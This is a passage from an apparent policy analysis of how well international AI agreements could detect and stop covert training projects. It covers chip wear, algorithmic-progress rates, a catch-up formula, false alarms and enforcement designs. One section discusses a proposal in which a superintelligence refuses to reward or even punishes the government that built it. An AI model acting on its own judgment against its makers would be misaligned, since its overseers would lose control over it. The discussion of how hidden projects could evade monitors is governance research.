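Several things should lower the remaining risk over time. Chips wear out, and their owners can't easily replace them once monitors are watching the factories. Inspectors can narrow their search by crossing off buildings they have already checked. Each year also gives an unhappy engineer another chance to report an illicit project, and better tools should help monitors see what chips are doing. But researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute, ordinary computers get faster, and know-how spreads as people publish and change jobs. A country with ten or twenty years might also build a secret chip factory.

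Some of these changes are harder for governments to undo than others. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It rates the discovery of a way to fool chip-monitoring devices as reversible, because engineers can fix the devices. Losing track of chips is difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress and the training of a dangerous model are both "almost impossible" to reverse. Nobody can erase knowledge of a method from the world, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone when each copy fits into about a terabyte.

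### How fast chips wear out

MIRI expects the number of hidden chips to fall as they burn out and monitors keep searching, but knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last. Meta's training run for Llama 3 gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate of new chips under heavy use. The run had one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips. Many interruptions had causes that did not destroy a chip, such as software faults, so the share of chips lost was probably well below 17 percent a year. But Meta's count covers only 54 days, and older chips may fail more often.

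The calculations below assume that the hidden stock of chips shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.15 a year, or about 14 percent annually. At that rate, half the chips would be gone after 4.6 years and 78 percent after ten.

An owner willing to wait could lose far fewer chips, because chips that are switched off in a warehouse should wear very slowly. They also draw almost no power for monitors to notice. A government could store its hidden chips until methods had improved enough, then run them all at once and leave monitors only a few months to find them. It would give up the research it could have done in the meantime, so waiting makes most sense for a sponsor that expects to learn from other people's work.

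New chips could also replace the broken ones. In the earlier example of a factory that reports good dies as scrap, the managers could remove 30,000 dies a year. If each became a chip as fast as an H100, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would grow towards 200,000, the size at which yearly losses would equal the additions.

In its post on non-parties, MIRI adds that chips become obsolete with age. This matters commercially, but an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new. Obsolescence makes a hidden project less dangerous only if the danger depends on the project keeping up with legal developers. It partly does under Plan A, but under a halt there would be nobody to keep up with.

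### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data as well as in methods. Many discussions start from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. In 2024 they analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Scher and Thiergart use the threefold rate to show that a training run requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 in 2024.

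Other methods give similar figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year.

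Some newer estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the work behind the threefold estimate, now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The new figure includes later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason, which the older one left out. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the error bars across the studies Ho collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The earlier work assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

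MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Scher, gives the highest of these estimates. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how quickly the compute needed fell. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute and was more capable, which implies a fall of about 40-fold a year.

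The method is fragile, since its results for individual scores range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two notoriously wasteful models had driven the result. Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and partly because newer models use more compute when they answer. But both expected the requirement for one score to fall by much more than threefold in the year to September 2026. Scher forecast 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

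Scher measured how fast developers catch up with what a leading model can already do. A follower knows that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A hidden project trying to reach an ability that no existing model has would have nothing to copy, so its progress might be much slower.

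Under a halt, a hidden project would run out of better models to learn from. Under Plan A, however, legal models would keep improving and people everywhere could use them, so a hidden project could collect the models' answers as training data. It would trail the legal developers, but it might progress at close to the catch-up rate.

### Would an agreement slow this progress?

Algorithmic progress might slow down if developers could no longer train ever larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the compute an LSTM did to reach one level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better level, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of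 the gains they could explain, measured logarithmically, to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data, both of which help more in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute requirements at the frontier fell about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. In very small training runs, the gain over the whole period was less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. They conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers could not use the methods that work best at large scale and might never discover some of them.

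The low figure is little reassurance about hidden projects, however, because hardly any would be that small. A single H100 can complete a 10¹⁶ FLOP run, typical of the small scales in the study, in under half a minute. Sixteen H100s running for a year could do about 15 times as much computation as the run that Gundlach and colleagues use to represent 2023. A hidden project would therefore benefit from almost everything researchers have already discovered. Only later discoveries would arrive more slowly, and even that conclusion depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, which Ho considers heroic.

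Other evidence is mixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of task that AI can complete, but the model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. Ho points out that AI kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Many of the innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue also needed few chips. A cap on compute would probably slow progress without coming close to stopping it, which is why Barnett expects any halt longer than a few months to need some restrictions on research too.

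Automated researchers could push the rate back up, including inside a hidden project. But in a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results.

### When a hidden project would catch up

A simple model puts these two rates together. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

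*years to catch up = ln(G) ÷ (g − d)*

Let G be the project's initial shortfall, which is the compute needed for a dangerous training run divided by the compute of the largest run the hidden chips could do. The compute needed falls at rate g and the hidden stock shrinks at rate d. Both are continuous yearly rates, so if the compute needed falls threefold each year, g = ln 3, or about 1.10. After t years the shortfall is G × e^(−(g − d)t), and the project can do the dangerous run once this reaches 1. If g is no larger than d, the project never catches up.

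Suppose G is 1,000. A project with 100,000 H100e could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so dangerous training would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Nobody knows the real figure. The table uses d = 0.15.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years if G = 100 | Years if G = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Illustration of strict limits on research | 41 | 61 |
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption for the MIRI draft | 18 | 27 |
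| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, at the frontier | 8 | 12 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 5 | 7 |
| 10-fold | Ho's newer guess for Epoch AI | 2 | 3 |
| 20-fold | Scher's best guess for MIRI, catch-up only | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The speed of algorithmic progress matters far more than the number of hidden chips. Finding 90 percent of the hidden chips on the first day would gain about 2.4 extra years at threefold progress, but about 20 years at 1.3-fold. If the hidden stock were 10,000 H100e, MIRI's lowest guess, rather than 500,000, its highest, that would add about four years at threefold progress and 35 at 1.3-fold.

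Wear matters much only when progress is slow. If the chips never failed, catching up would take 6 years instead of 7 at threefold progress, but 26 years instead of 61 at 1.3-fold. To keep a project from ever catching up, the percentage of its chips lost each year must at least match the yearly percentage fall in the compute requirement. At threefold progress, that means losing two-thirds of the stock every year, which seems hopeless. At 1.3-fold progress, it means losing 23 percent. If monitors found a tenth of the remaining chips each year, the combined losses from discovery and wear would almost reach that level, and catching up would take centuries.

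The agreement's thresholds also become less effective over time. With threefold progress a year, after about five and a half years a run at the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would match the largest runs of 2026. To offset the same progress, the registration limit would have to fall from 16 H100e to one in about two and a half years. The draft allows its technical body to tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, unless the Executive Council objects. But each cut would bring many more owners under the rules, first small firms and university groups and eventually people with a good gaming computer. Barnett thinks that compute-based controls would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

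Cheaper hardware would bring that day closer for anyone who can still buy it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this would reduce the cost of a $1 billion training run to about $1.1 million in five years. An agreement that controlled chip factories should slow hardware improvement considerably, and Rahman assumed only 6 percent a year under the MIRI draft.

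The formula treats progress as smooth, though a single discovery could remove most of the shortfall in a day. It also ignores the fact that monitors can't observe G. Barnett warns that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody can tell in advance how much hardware is too much or what a model will be able to do. Governments might not learn that a hidden project had caught up until they saw what it did next.

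### How small risks add up

A project that is unlikely to succeed in any one year may still be likely to succeed eventually. Suppose that 20 governments or organisations could each host an illicit project, and that each has a 0.2 percent chance a year of producing something dangerous. This might be a 2 percent chance of starting a project, times a 50 percent chance that nobody stops it, times a 20 percent chance that it works. If the hosts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within 15 years is:

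*1 − 0.998^(20 × 15) ≈ 45 percent*

The yearly risks add up in the same way as the chances that each of 300 people will report a hidden data centre, but here the accumulation works against the monitors. The total risk depends heavily on whether the yearly chance rises or falls.

| Each host's yearly chance, starting at 0.2% | Chance of at least one success in 15 years |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 8% |
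| Halves every five years | 24% |
| Stays the same | 45% |
| Doubles every five years | 85% |

If the annual risk halves every year, the total risk stays near 8 percent however long the agreement lasts, but if the annual risk stays constant, the total reaches 86 percent after 50 years. An agreement with a slightly higher annual risk at the start could therefore be much safer in the long run if that risk falls quickly.

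The risk follows a less regular pattern in the catch-up model, where a project has almost no chance of success until it has enough compute and a much higher chance afterwards. If no host could succeed for seven years and each then had a 0.2 percent chance a year, the total chance of a success over 15 years would be 27 percent. It would be higher if each host's yearly chance kept rising as methods improved.

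The hosts' chances would really differ, but this hardly affects the result. If two large powers each had a 1.1 percent yearly chance and the other 18 hosts had 0.1 percent each, the sum would still be 4 percent a year and the 15-year total 45 percent.

The assumption that the projects succeed or fail independently is more doubtful, because a leaked training method or a flaw in the devices that monitors rely on would help every project at once. In the extreme case where all 20 hosts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success in 15 years is only 3 percent, the same as for one host, but success would mean 20 dangerous projects instead of one.

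In a more realistic example, the hosts share one uncertainty. Suppose dangerous AI is equally likely to be hard to build, which makes each host's yearly chance 0.02 percent, or easier, which makes it 0.38 percent. The average is still 0.2 percent, but the 15-year total falls from 45 to 37 percent. Hosts can also raise the total by influencing one another, because a government that suspects its rival of running a covert project is more likely to start its own.

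### What silence proves

As the years pass without a discovery, governments may become more confident that no covert project exists. How much more confident they should be depends on how good the search is. If p is the probability that a project existed at the start, and q is the chance of finding such a project in any given year, the probability that it exists after n years without a discovery is:

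*p(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)]*

The table starts from a probability of 20 percent. The 8 percent detection rate is the rough estimate from the record of secret weapons programmes.

| Yearly chance of finding a project | After five years of silence | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 0.7% |
| 8% | 14% | 10% |
| 2%, because monitors are looking in the wrong place | 18% | 17% |

Five years without a detection are strong evidence that no project exists if the search is good, but almost no evidence if it is poor, and monitors may not know which kind they have. Suppose their methods are equally likely to find 30 percent of projects a year or none at all. After five years without a detection, the probability of a project is still 13 percent. It can never fall below 11 percent, because the longer nothing turns up, the more likely it is that any surviving project is one the monitors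 can't detect. Waiting would not solve this, but a test might, in which a government hides a cluster of its own, with the other side's consent, to see whether inspectors find it.

Finding no old projects is also weak evidence about whether new ones have started. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that somebody started a project, and monitors found 30 percent of undiscovered projects each year, the probability that one remained undiscovered after each year's search would settle at around 5 percent.

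Any project that has survived is meanwhile becoming more dangerous. With threefold progress and d = 0.15, a 1,000-fold shortfall in compute shrinks to about ninefold in five years. Over the same period, a good search would reduce the probability that the project exists from 20 to 4 percent. Governments would then have good reason to think a covert project unlikely, but any that did exist would be close to having enough compute.

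### A halt that lasts or a window that closes

MIRI and the Plan A team mostly agree about these forces but plan for different lengths of time. MIRI is prepared for a halt of years or decades. Over that time, it expects the hidden stock to shrink, but it also expects methods to improve unless governments restrict research.

The Plan A team treats the safe period as temporary, partly because it thinks the hidden 1.5 percent of compute would become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Astral Codex Ten gives another reason, which would apply even if monitors had found every chip at the start. Once somebody can train a dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university department, anyone could be hiding a few such machines, and countries that distrust each other could no longer verify a deal. According to the post, this will probably happen within a few decades, and governments could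 slow the process cheaply, but stopping it might take authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of the economy.

A team member in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A* explains that the plan therefore lets legal developers grow mainly by adding chips, and heavily limits new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to covert projects. MIRI would restrict both, so the two groups differ less about research than one might expect from their attitudes to a halt.

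The table shows roughly how large a hidden project's initial shortfall would have to be to keep it from catching up during the 11 years of Plan A or a 30-year halt. The estimates come from the catch-up model, again with d = 0.15.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Shortfall needed for 11 years | Shortfall needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3 | 29 |
| 1.5-fold | 17 | 2,100 |
| 3-fold | 34,000 | 2 trillion |

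At threefold progress, neither plan looks safe with limits on compute alone. At 1.3-fold, both look fairly safe. At 1.5-fold, Plan A could probably survive a mediocre search for chips, while a 30-year halt would need a very good one. So the longer an agreement has to last, the more it depends on restricting research, which MIRI itself does not yet know how to define. New methods should come more slowly when nobody is training larger models, which may give a halt one advantage.

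Plan A relies mainly on lie detectors and better chip monitoring, which it expects by 2040. One good lie-detector test could reduce the estimated risk more than years without signs of a covert project. If the probability of a covert project were 10 percent, and questioning officials would expose 90 percent of such projects, a clean result would lower the probability to about 1 percent. This assumes that the technology works, that the people questioned would know about the project, and that leaders agree to the tests. A government hiding a project would have the strongest reason to refuse, but refusing would make other governments more suspicious.

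## What could members do about a project they find or suspect?

Finding a project lowers the risk only if somebody stops it before it succeeds. Other members therefore have to decide how to respond when a government refuses a lie-detector test, or when analysts notice large chillers behind an unmarked warehouse.

### From a complaint to an air strike

The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for the early steps. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies the other's government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the explanation is unconvincing, the member can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until they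 arrive, officials from other member states may search people and vehicles leaving the site.

A day's notice would probably not be enough to hide a large cluster. A site with 10,000 H100s has about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, and the owner would have to move them out past the officials at the gate. The operators could quickly erase records of what the chips had computed, but an unregistered cluster breaks the rules whatever it was used for.

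If the complaint, the explanation and the notice took a week in all, a project with 100,000 H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 times the draft's ceiling, before inspectors arrived. Inspections on this timetable can't stop a large cluster from finishing a forbidden training run, but they could interrupt research that takes years.

The council's voting rule is a more serious problem. The council approves inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council agrees to change the limit. If each building counted as a separate inspection, inspectors could not visit every site in a 34-site training network in one year.

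If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging the project's computers over a network, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre. Except in emergencies, members should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

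A member may take a Protective Action without the council's approval if it has credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence. It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate, apparently even if one of their own data centres has been bombed, and it is hard to imagine a major power keeping that promise.

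Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals who face an urgent common threat.

Iran's nuclear programme shows that these measures can take years, while members of an AI agreement might have only months. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western governments had exposed sixteen years earlier. Diplomacy accounts for some of the delay, since Iran accepted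 limits in 2015 in return for relief from most of the sanctions.

### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence by denial means threatening to stop a project before it succeeds, and it works only if members act quickly. In the earlier example of a government considering a covert project during a halt, a 70 percent chance of being caught made cheating a bad bet, but this assumed that other countries always stopped the projects they found. If they stopped only half of those projects in time, the chance of success would rise from 7.5 to about 16 percent and the expected gain from 30 to 65, well above the expected penalty of 35.

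Members would also hesitate to attack a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea built its weapons despite severe sanctions, while Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, suffered sabotage and air strikes. According to RAND, the United States and China hold 89 percent of the world's computing capacity, so most of the chips that could be hidden are in countries that other members could not safely bomb. Against either country, they would have to rely mainly on sanctions, covert sabotage and the threat of resuming their own AI development.

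Plan A tries to avoid this problem with what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each of the two governments puts valuable data centres where the other could easily destroy them. Friedman mentions Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that broke the deal could then lose much of its legal AI industry without anyone attacking its territory.

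This should strongly deter openly racing ahead with declared chips. Whether it would deter a covert project is less clear, because the hidden chips would survive. If each side destroyed the other's data centres, a secret stock of 500,000 H100e might go from a tiny fraction of the world's compute to one of the largest stocks left.

Projects spread over many sites are also hard to destroy. If members found and disabled 15 of 20 equal sites, the project would keep a quarter of its chips. In the catch-up model, with threefold algorithmic progress a year and the remaining chips wearing out at a rate of 0.15 a year, the loss would delay the project by about a year and a half. Members would also have lost the advantage of surprise. If the sites were in ordinary city buildings, police raids would be much safer than missiles but would need the host government's help.

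The hardest sponsor to deter is one that expects to finish before anyone can react. MIRI thinks other countries would probably try to sabotage such a project. But countries that had their own chips and doubted they could stop the project might abandon the agreement and join the race. Knowing this, members might feel pressure to strike early, while their evidence was still weak.

### Punishing a project that succeeds

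A government that secretly built a controllable superintelligence might be too powerful for other countries to punish. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that the superintelligence itself could punish that government. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks a widely supported agreement should lose more than they gained. A future AI would probably learn of this norm from its training data. If it shared ordinary human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward its makers, or even punish them.

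The proposal needs no inspectors or new institutions, and it applies when ordinary punishment has failed. Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives "at least marginally". A project could try to build an AI that obeyed its makers and ignored other people's agreements. Manheim replies that such an AI would be untrustworthy and building it self-defeating. That may be true, but a government willing to cheat is probably more confident than Manheim that it could keep its own AI loyal.

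States could make a similar promise about the penalties they themselves impose. In the earlier example, with a 60 percent chance of being caught and an expected gain of 40 units, a penalty of 50 was too small to deter cheating, but anything above 67 would be enough. A penalty larger than the full prize of 400 units would leave a wide margin. But a larger promised penalty would do more harm to a country that members wrongly accused, and it would give a government whose covert project had just been discovered more reason to speed up instead of surrendering.

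### Drawing in or isolating other countries

Members would prefer countries outside the agreement to join. Under MIRI's proposal, members would offer them access to computing clusters for socially useful work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs of taking part. Countries that refused could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them from members, and their companies could not sell AI services in member states. Losing those customers would remove much of the commercial advantage of ignoring the rules, but it would matter less to a government that wanted AI for its army or secret police.

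Under the draft, members' citizens and companies may not fund, host, teach or equip forbidden research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a non-party state to continue such work would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes discouraging people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such states, and funding safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive to hire away. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent from 1994, when the International Science and Technology Center began helping former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work. The threat of arrest would probably deter researchers who hoped to return home, but it would have little effect on those happy to leave for good.

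A member could not escape enforcement by withdrawing. During its twelve-month notice period it would have to help neutralise its large clusters, and it would still face Protective Actions if it then raced for superintelligence. A government leaving in order to race would have little reason to cooperate, though its notice would at least warn the other members.

All of this assumes that the United States and China lead the enforcement. Another proposal is for middle powers, countries that cannot win an AI race or stop one alone, to form a coalition without waiting for those two. Their agreement would take effect once members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both thresholds.

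The coalition would publish red lines for AI research and attach a penalty to each. All members would impose the penalties together, starting with tighter export controls and rising through sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack, so that they could claim a right of self-defence. The coalition would have considerable leverage if the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea joined, because the chip industry depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. If one superpower then joined, the other would face isolation from most of the world.

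A critic of the idea objects that the United States could pressure coalition members one at a time until some left. Its supporters suggest heavy penalties for leaving, but admit that members would need to be deeply convinced of the danger. They also think economic pressure must come early, because a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept a few years of isolation for the chance of permanent dominance.

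### When most alarms are false

Enforcement can also hit the wrong target. Real violations should be rare, and when a violation is rare, even a fairly accurate alarm is usually wrong. Suppose monitors examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, of which five contain an illicit project. Their test flags 90 percent of the real projects and 5 percent of the innocent buildings. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the error rates of such a test. The chance that a flagged building contains a project is:

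*P(project | alarm) = p × t ÷ [p × t + (1 − p) × f]*

Here p is the share of buildings that contain a project (0.5 percent), t is the share of real projects the test flags, and f is the share of buildings without a project that it flags. About 8 percent of the flagged buildings would contain a project, so of 54 alarms, about 50 would be false.

Further checks help a great deal if their errors are independent. The table shows the results if each check is as accurate as the original test and monitors stop investigating any building that passes a check.

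| Checks failed | Real projects still suspected | Innocent buildings still suspected | Chance that a suspect is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 97% |

Requiring three failed checks nearly eliminates wrongful accusations, but it lets more than a quarter of real projects escape. In practice the checks would be less independent. A secret military site with its own power supply might look suspicious on satellite images, in electricity records and to informants, and still have nothing to do with AI.

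How certain members should be before they strike depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If H is the harm they would prevent by destroying a real project and C is the cost of attacking an innocent site, a strike is worthwhile only when:

*P(project) > C ÷ (C + H)*

If H is nine times C, the chance has to be above 10 percent, so one alarm would not be enough but two would. If H is 100 times C, a 1 percent chance is enough. A government that set H that high would attack after every alarm in the example and hit about 50 innocent buildings to destroy four or five real projects. Leaders who think superintelligence would kill everyone might set H even higher.

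But most projects would not succeed, so H should be the harm from superintelligence multiplied by the chance that this project would build it. The formula also compares a strike only with doing nothing, but members could usually inspect the building first. Weak evidence is enough to justify an inspection, though the draft's limit of 20 a year would leave 34 of the 54 alarms unchecked if all the buildings were in one country.

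No one has published an estimate of the harm a wrongful strike would do. The destroyed hardware would probably be a small part of it, since 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million at 2025 prices. The strike could also kill the people working there and provoke retaliation, perhaps from a country with nuclear weapons. Other members might leave the agreement or start hiding their own chips to protect them. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is an extreme example of acting on bad evidence. The United States and its allies justified it largely by claiming that Iraq had illegal weapons programmes, but investigators later found no active ones. More than 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

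The exposed data centres in Plan A could make mistakes more likely. Countries can hide some of their nuclear missiles well enough to survive an attack, so a leader who receives a false warning does not have to respond immediately. Friedman points out that the data centres would have no such protection. A government that feared losing its own data centres might attack the other side's first, or act on an alarm before checking it.

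### Who decides that the evidence is sufficient?

Someone has to decide whether a gap in the chip count is a clerical error or a secret cluster. A critic of the AI Futures Project argues that Plan A details how governments would monitor each other's computing and how they could destroy it, but barely covers how they would settle a dispute before resorting to destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators find this acceptable, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. More generally, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

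The critic thinks countries sign agreements partly to avoid this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Leaders would be reluctant to put so much of their economy within a rival's reach without knowing what steps would come before the use of force. The critic also doubts that such a procedure would be easy to design, because one that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

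A member of the Plan A team replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen correctly. The team would welcome a better proposal, and considers even its loose arrangement a large improvement on having none. The critic answered that the looseness would discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other has this ability. The warning of a dangerous AI project would more likely come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Each government would then worry that the other might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, perhaps because the other's economy depended less on chips.

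The MIRI draft has a clearer procedure, but the country that takes a Protective Action judges the evidence first, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself, while a smaller country would have no veto.

Disputes about hardware should be easier to settle than disputes about research, because inspectors can count the chips in an unregistered cluster but can't measure whether a new training method is too dangerous. Members could also agree in advance how to respond to each kind of finding, as the middle-power proposal suggests. They would then have less room to argue about penalties, but they could still dispute the finding itself, and such disputes can last years. American analysts suspected a weapons programme within a year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but scientists settled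 the cause only after fifteen years. Officials can also explain away a real warning because acting on it would be expensive or embarrassing.

### Limiting the harm from projects that nobody stops

Resilience offers some protection even if monitors miss a project. It means reducing the damage a dangerous AI could do, for example by fixing software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping hospitals and power grids able to run without their usual computers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models safe and stopping their spread.

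If these resilience measures halved the chance that a dangerous model caused serious harm, they would halve the residual risk, including the risk from projects that nobody found. They would also help against a small group that used an existing model to make a pathogen or attack a hospital. Because they don't require accusing anyone, they carry no risk of a wrongful strike.

Scher and colleagues support this work but don't think it is enough. Some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against, and biological weapons may be one example. Defenders might eventually win in other areas, for instance by securing all important software, but attackers could have capable AI before the software was secured. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody had prepared for.

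Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful that AI could overwhelm society so quickly. They think that people and organisations, more than the technology's abilities, will limit how fast AI changes the world, and they criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would easily overcome those limits. If they are right, a hidden project that succeeded would still need time to gain power from its model, and a well-prepared society could use that time to respond. Resilience would help mainly against weaker models if Scher and colleagues are right.

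Companies are giving attackers more targets by making AI integral to critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that this is happening in the United States faster than safeguards can keep up. A grid operator that relies on AI to balance supply and demand would need a way to keep the power on without it.

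## Which kind of agreement leaves the least risk, and is it worth having?

Under any agreement, some chips would go undetected and some projects would continue even after they were found. How dangerous an undetected project becomes depends partly on what the rules let everyone else do, and the proposed agreements differ most on this point.

### Four designs

A long halt freezes legal AI at roughly the level it had reached when governments signed. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S, and the MIRI draft is the most detailed version. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) says its variants differ mainly in what would end the halt, such as progress in safety research, working lie detectors or more intelligent humans. Until then, a hidden project would only have to pass the level at which legal AI was frozen to take the lead.

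*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the Plan A team's two objections to a halt: it will almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, perhaps leaving a worse political climate for the race that follows, and the longer it lasts, the greater the chance that somebody secretly builds superintelligence. Supporters of a halt reply that solving the safety problem may take all that time. One of them, commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post, suggested that people might be further from knowing how to make a superintelligence share human values than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and wanted to use the halt to raise human intelligence. A member of the Plan A team answered that a large rise across the whole population would take at least 40 years even if everything went quickly, and that many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are already very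 clever. The team still thinks a halt might turn out to be the better plan.

Plan A keeps the AI frontier advancing by adding legal chips every year. Rodriguez and Cox report the team's view that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. The main objection is that the legal chips would still exist if the deal failed.

Some commenters would therefore restrict chips heavily and let algorithms improve slowly. One of them, who had worked on the scenario for months, calls this "Plan A*" and thinks that in many cases it would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years on its own. Critics object that better algorithms, unlike extra chips, leak to hidden projects. Supporters reply that governments are much better at controlling objects than ideas.

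One commenter illustrated how hard it is to control ideas by imagining an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Its model is more pleasant to use and seems slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern for marine life. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubted that regulating ideas could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Larsen agrees that limits on compute would be easier to enforce than Plan A's limits on algorithms.

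The same commenter preferred to go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the teams who know how to run it. The commenter expected that if the deal then failed, the race would take 10 to 20 years to restart, leaving time to negotiate another. The world might also become more peaceful in that time, as France and Germany have since 1926.

Any chips that stayed hidden would then be worth far more, though the commenter expected most to break after about five years of use. Another participant objected that a long pause achieves less if nobody uses the time to develop better AI and apply it to safety.

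| Design | What a hidden project has to outdo | What members could race with if the deal failed |
|---|---|---|
| Long halt | Models frozen at the time of signing | The chips that existed at signing, less any that broke |
| Plan A | Legal models that keep improving | A vastly larger stock of chips |
| Few new chips, slow algorithms | Legal models that improve slowly | Roughly the original chips, with better methods |
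| Dismantled supply chain | Frozen models | Few chips and no way to make more for years |

If powerful AI keeps needing a lot of compute, Plan A leaves the least risk from hidden projects while it lasts. It also leaves the most dangerous situation if it ends early.

### The compute that Plan A builds up

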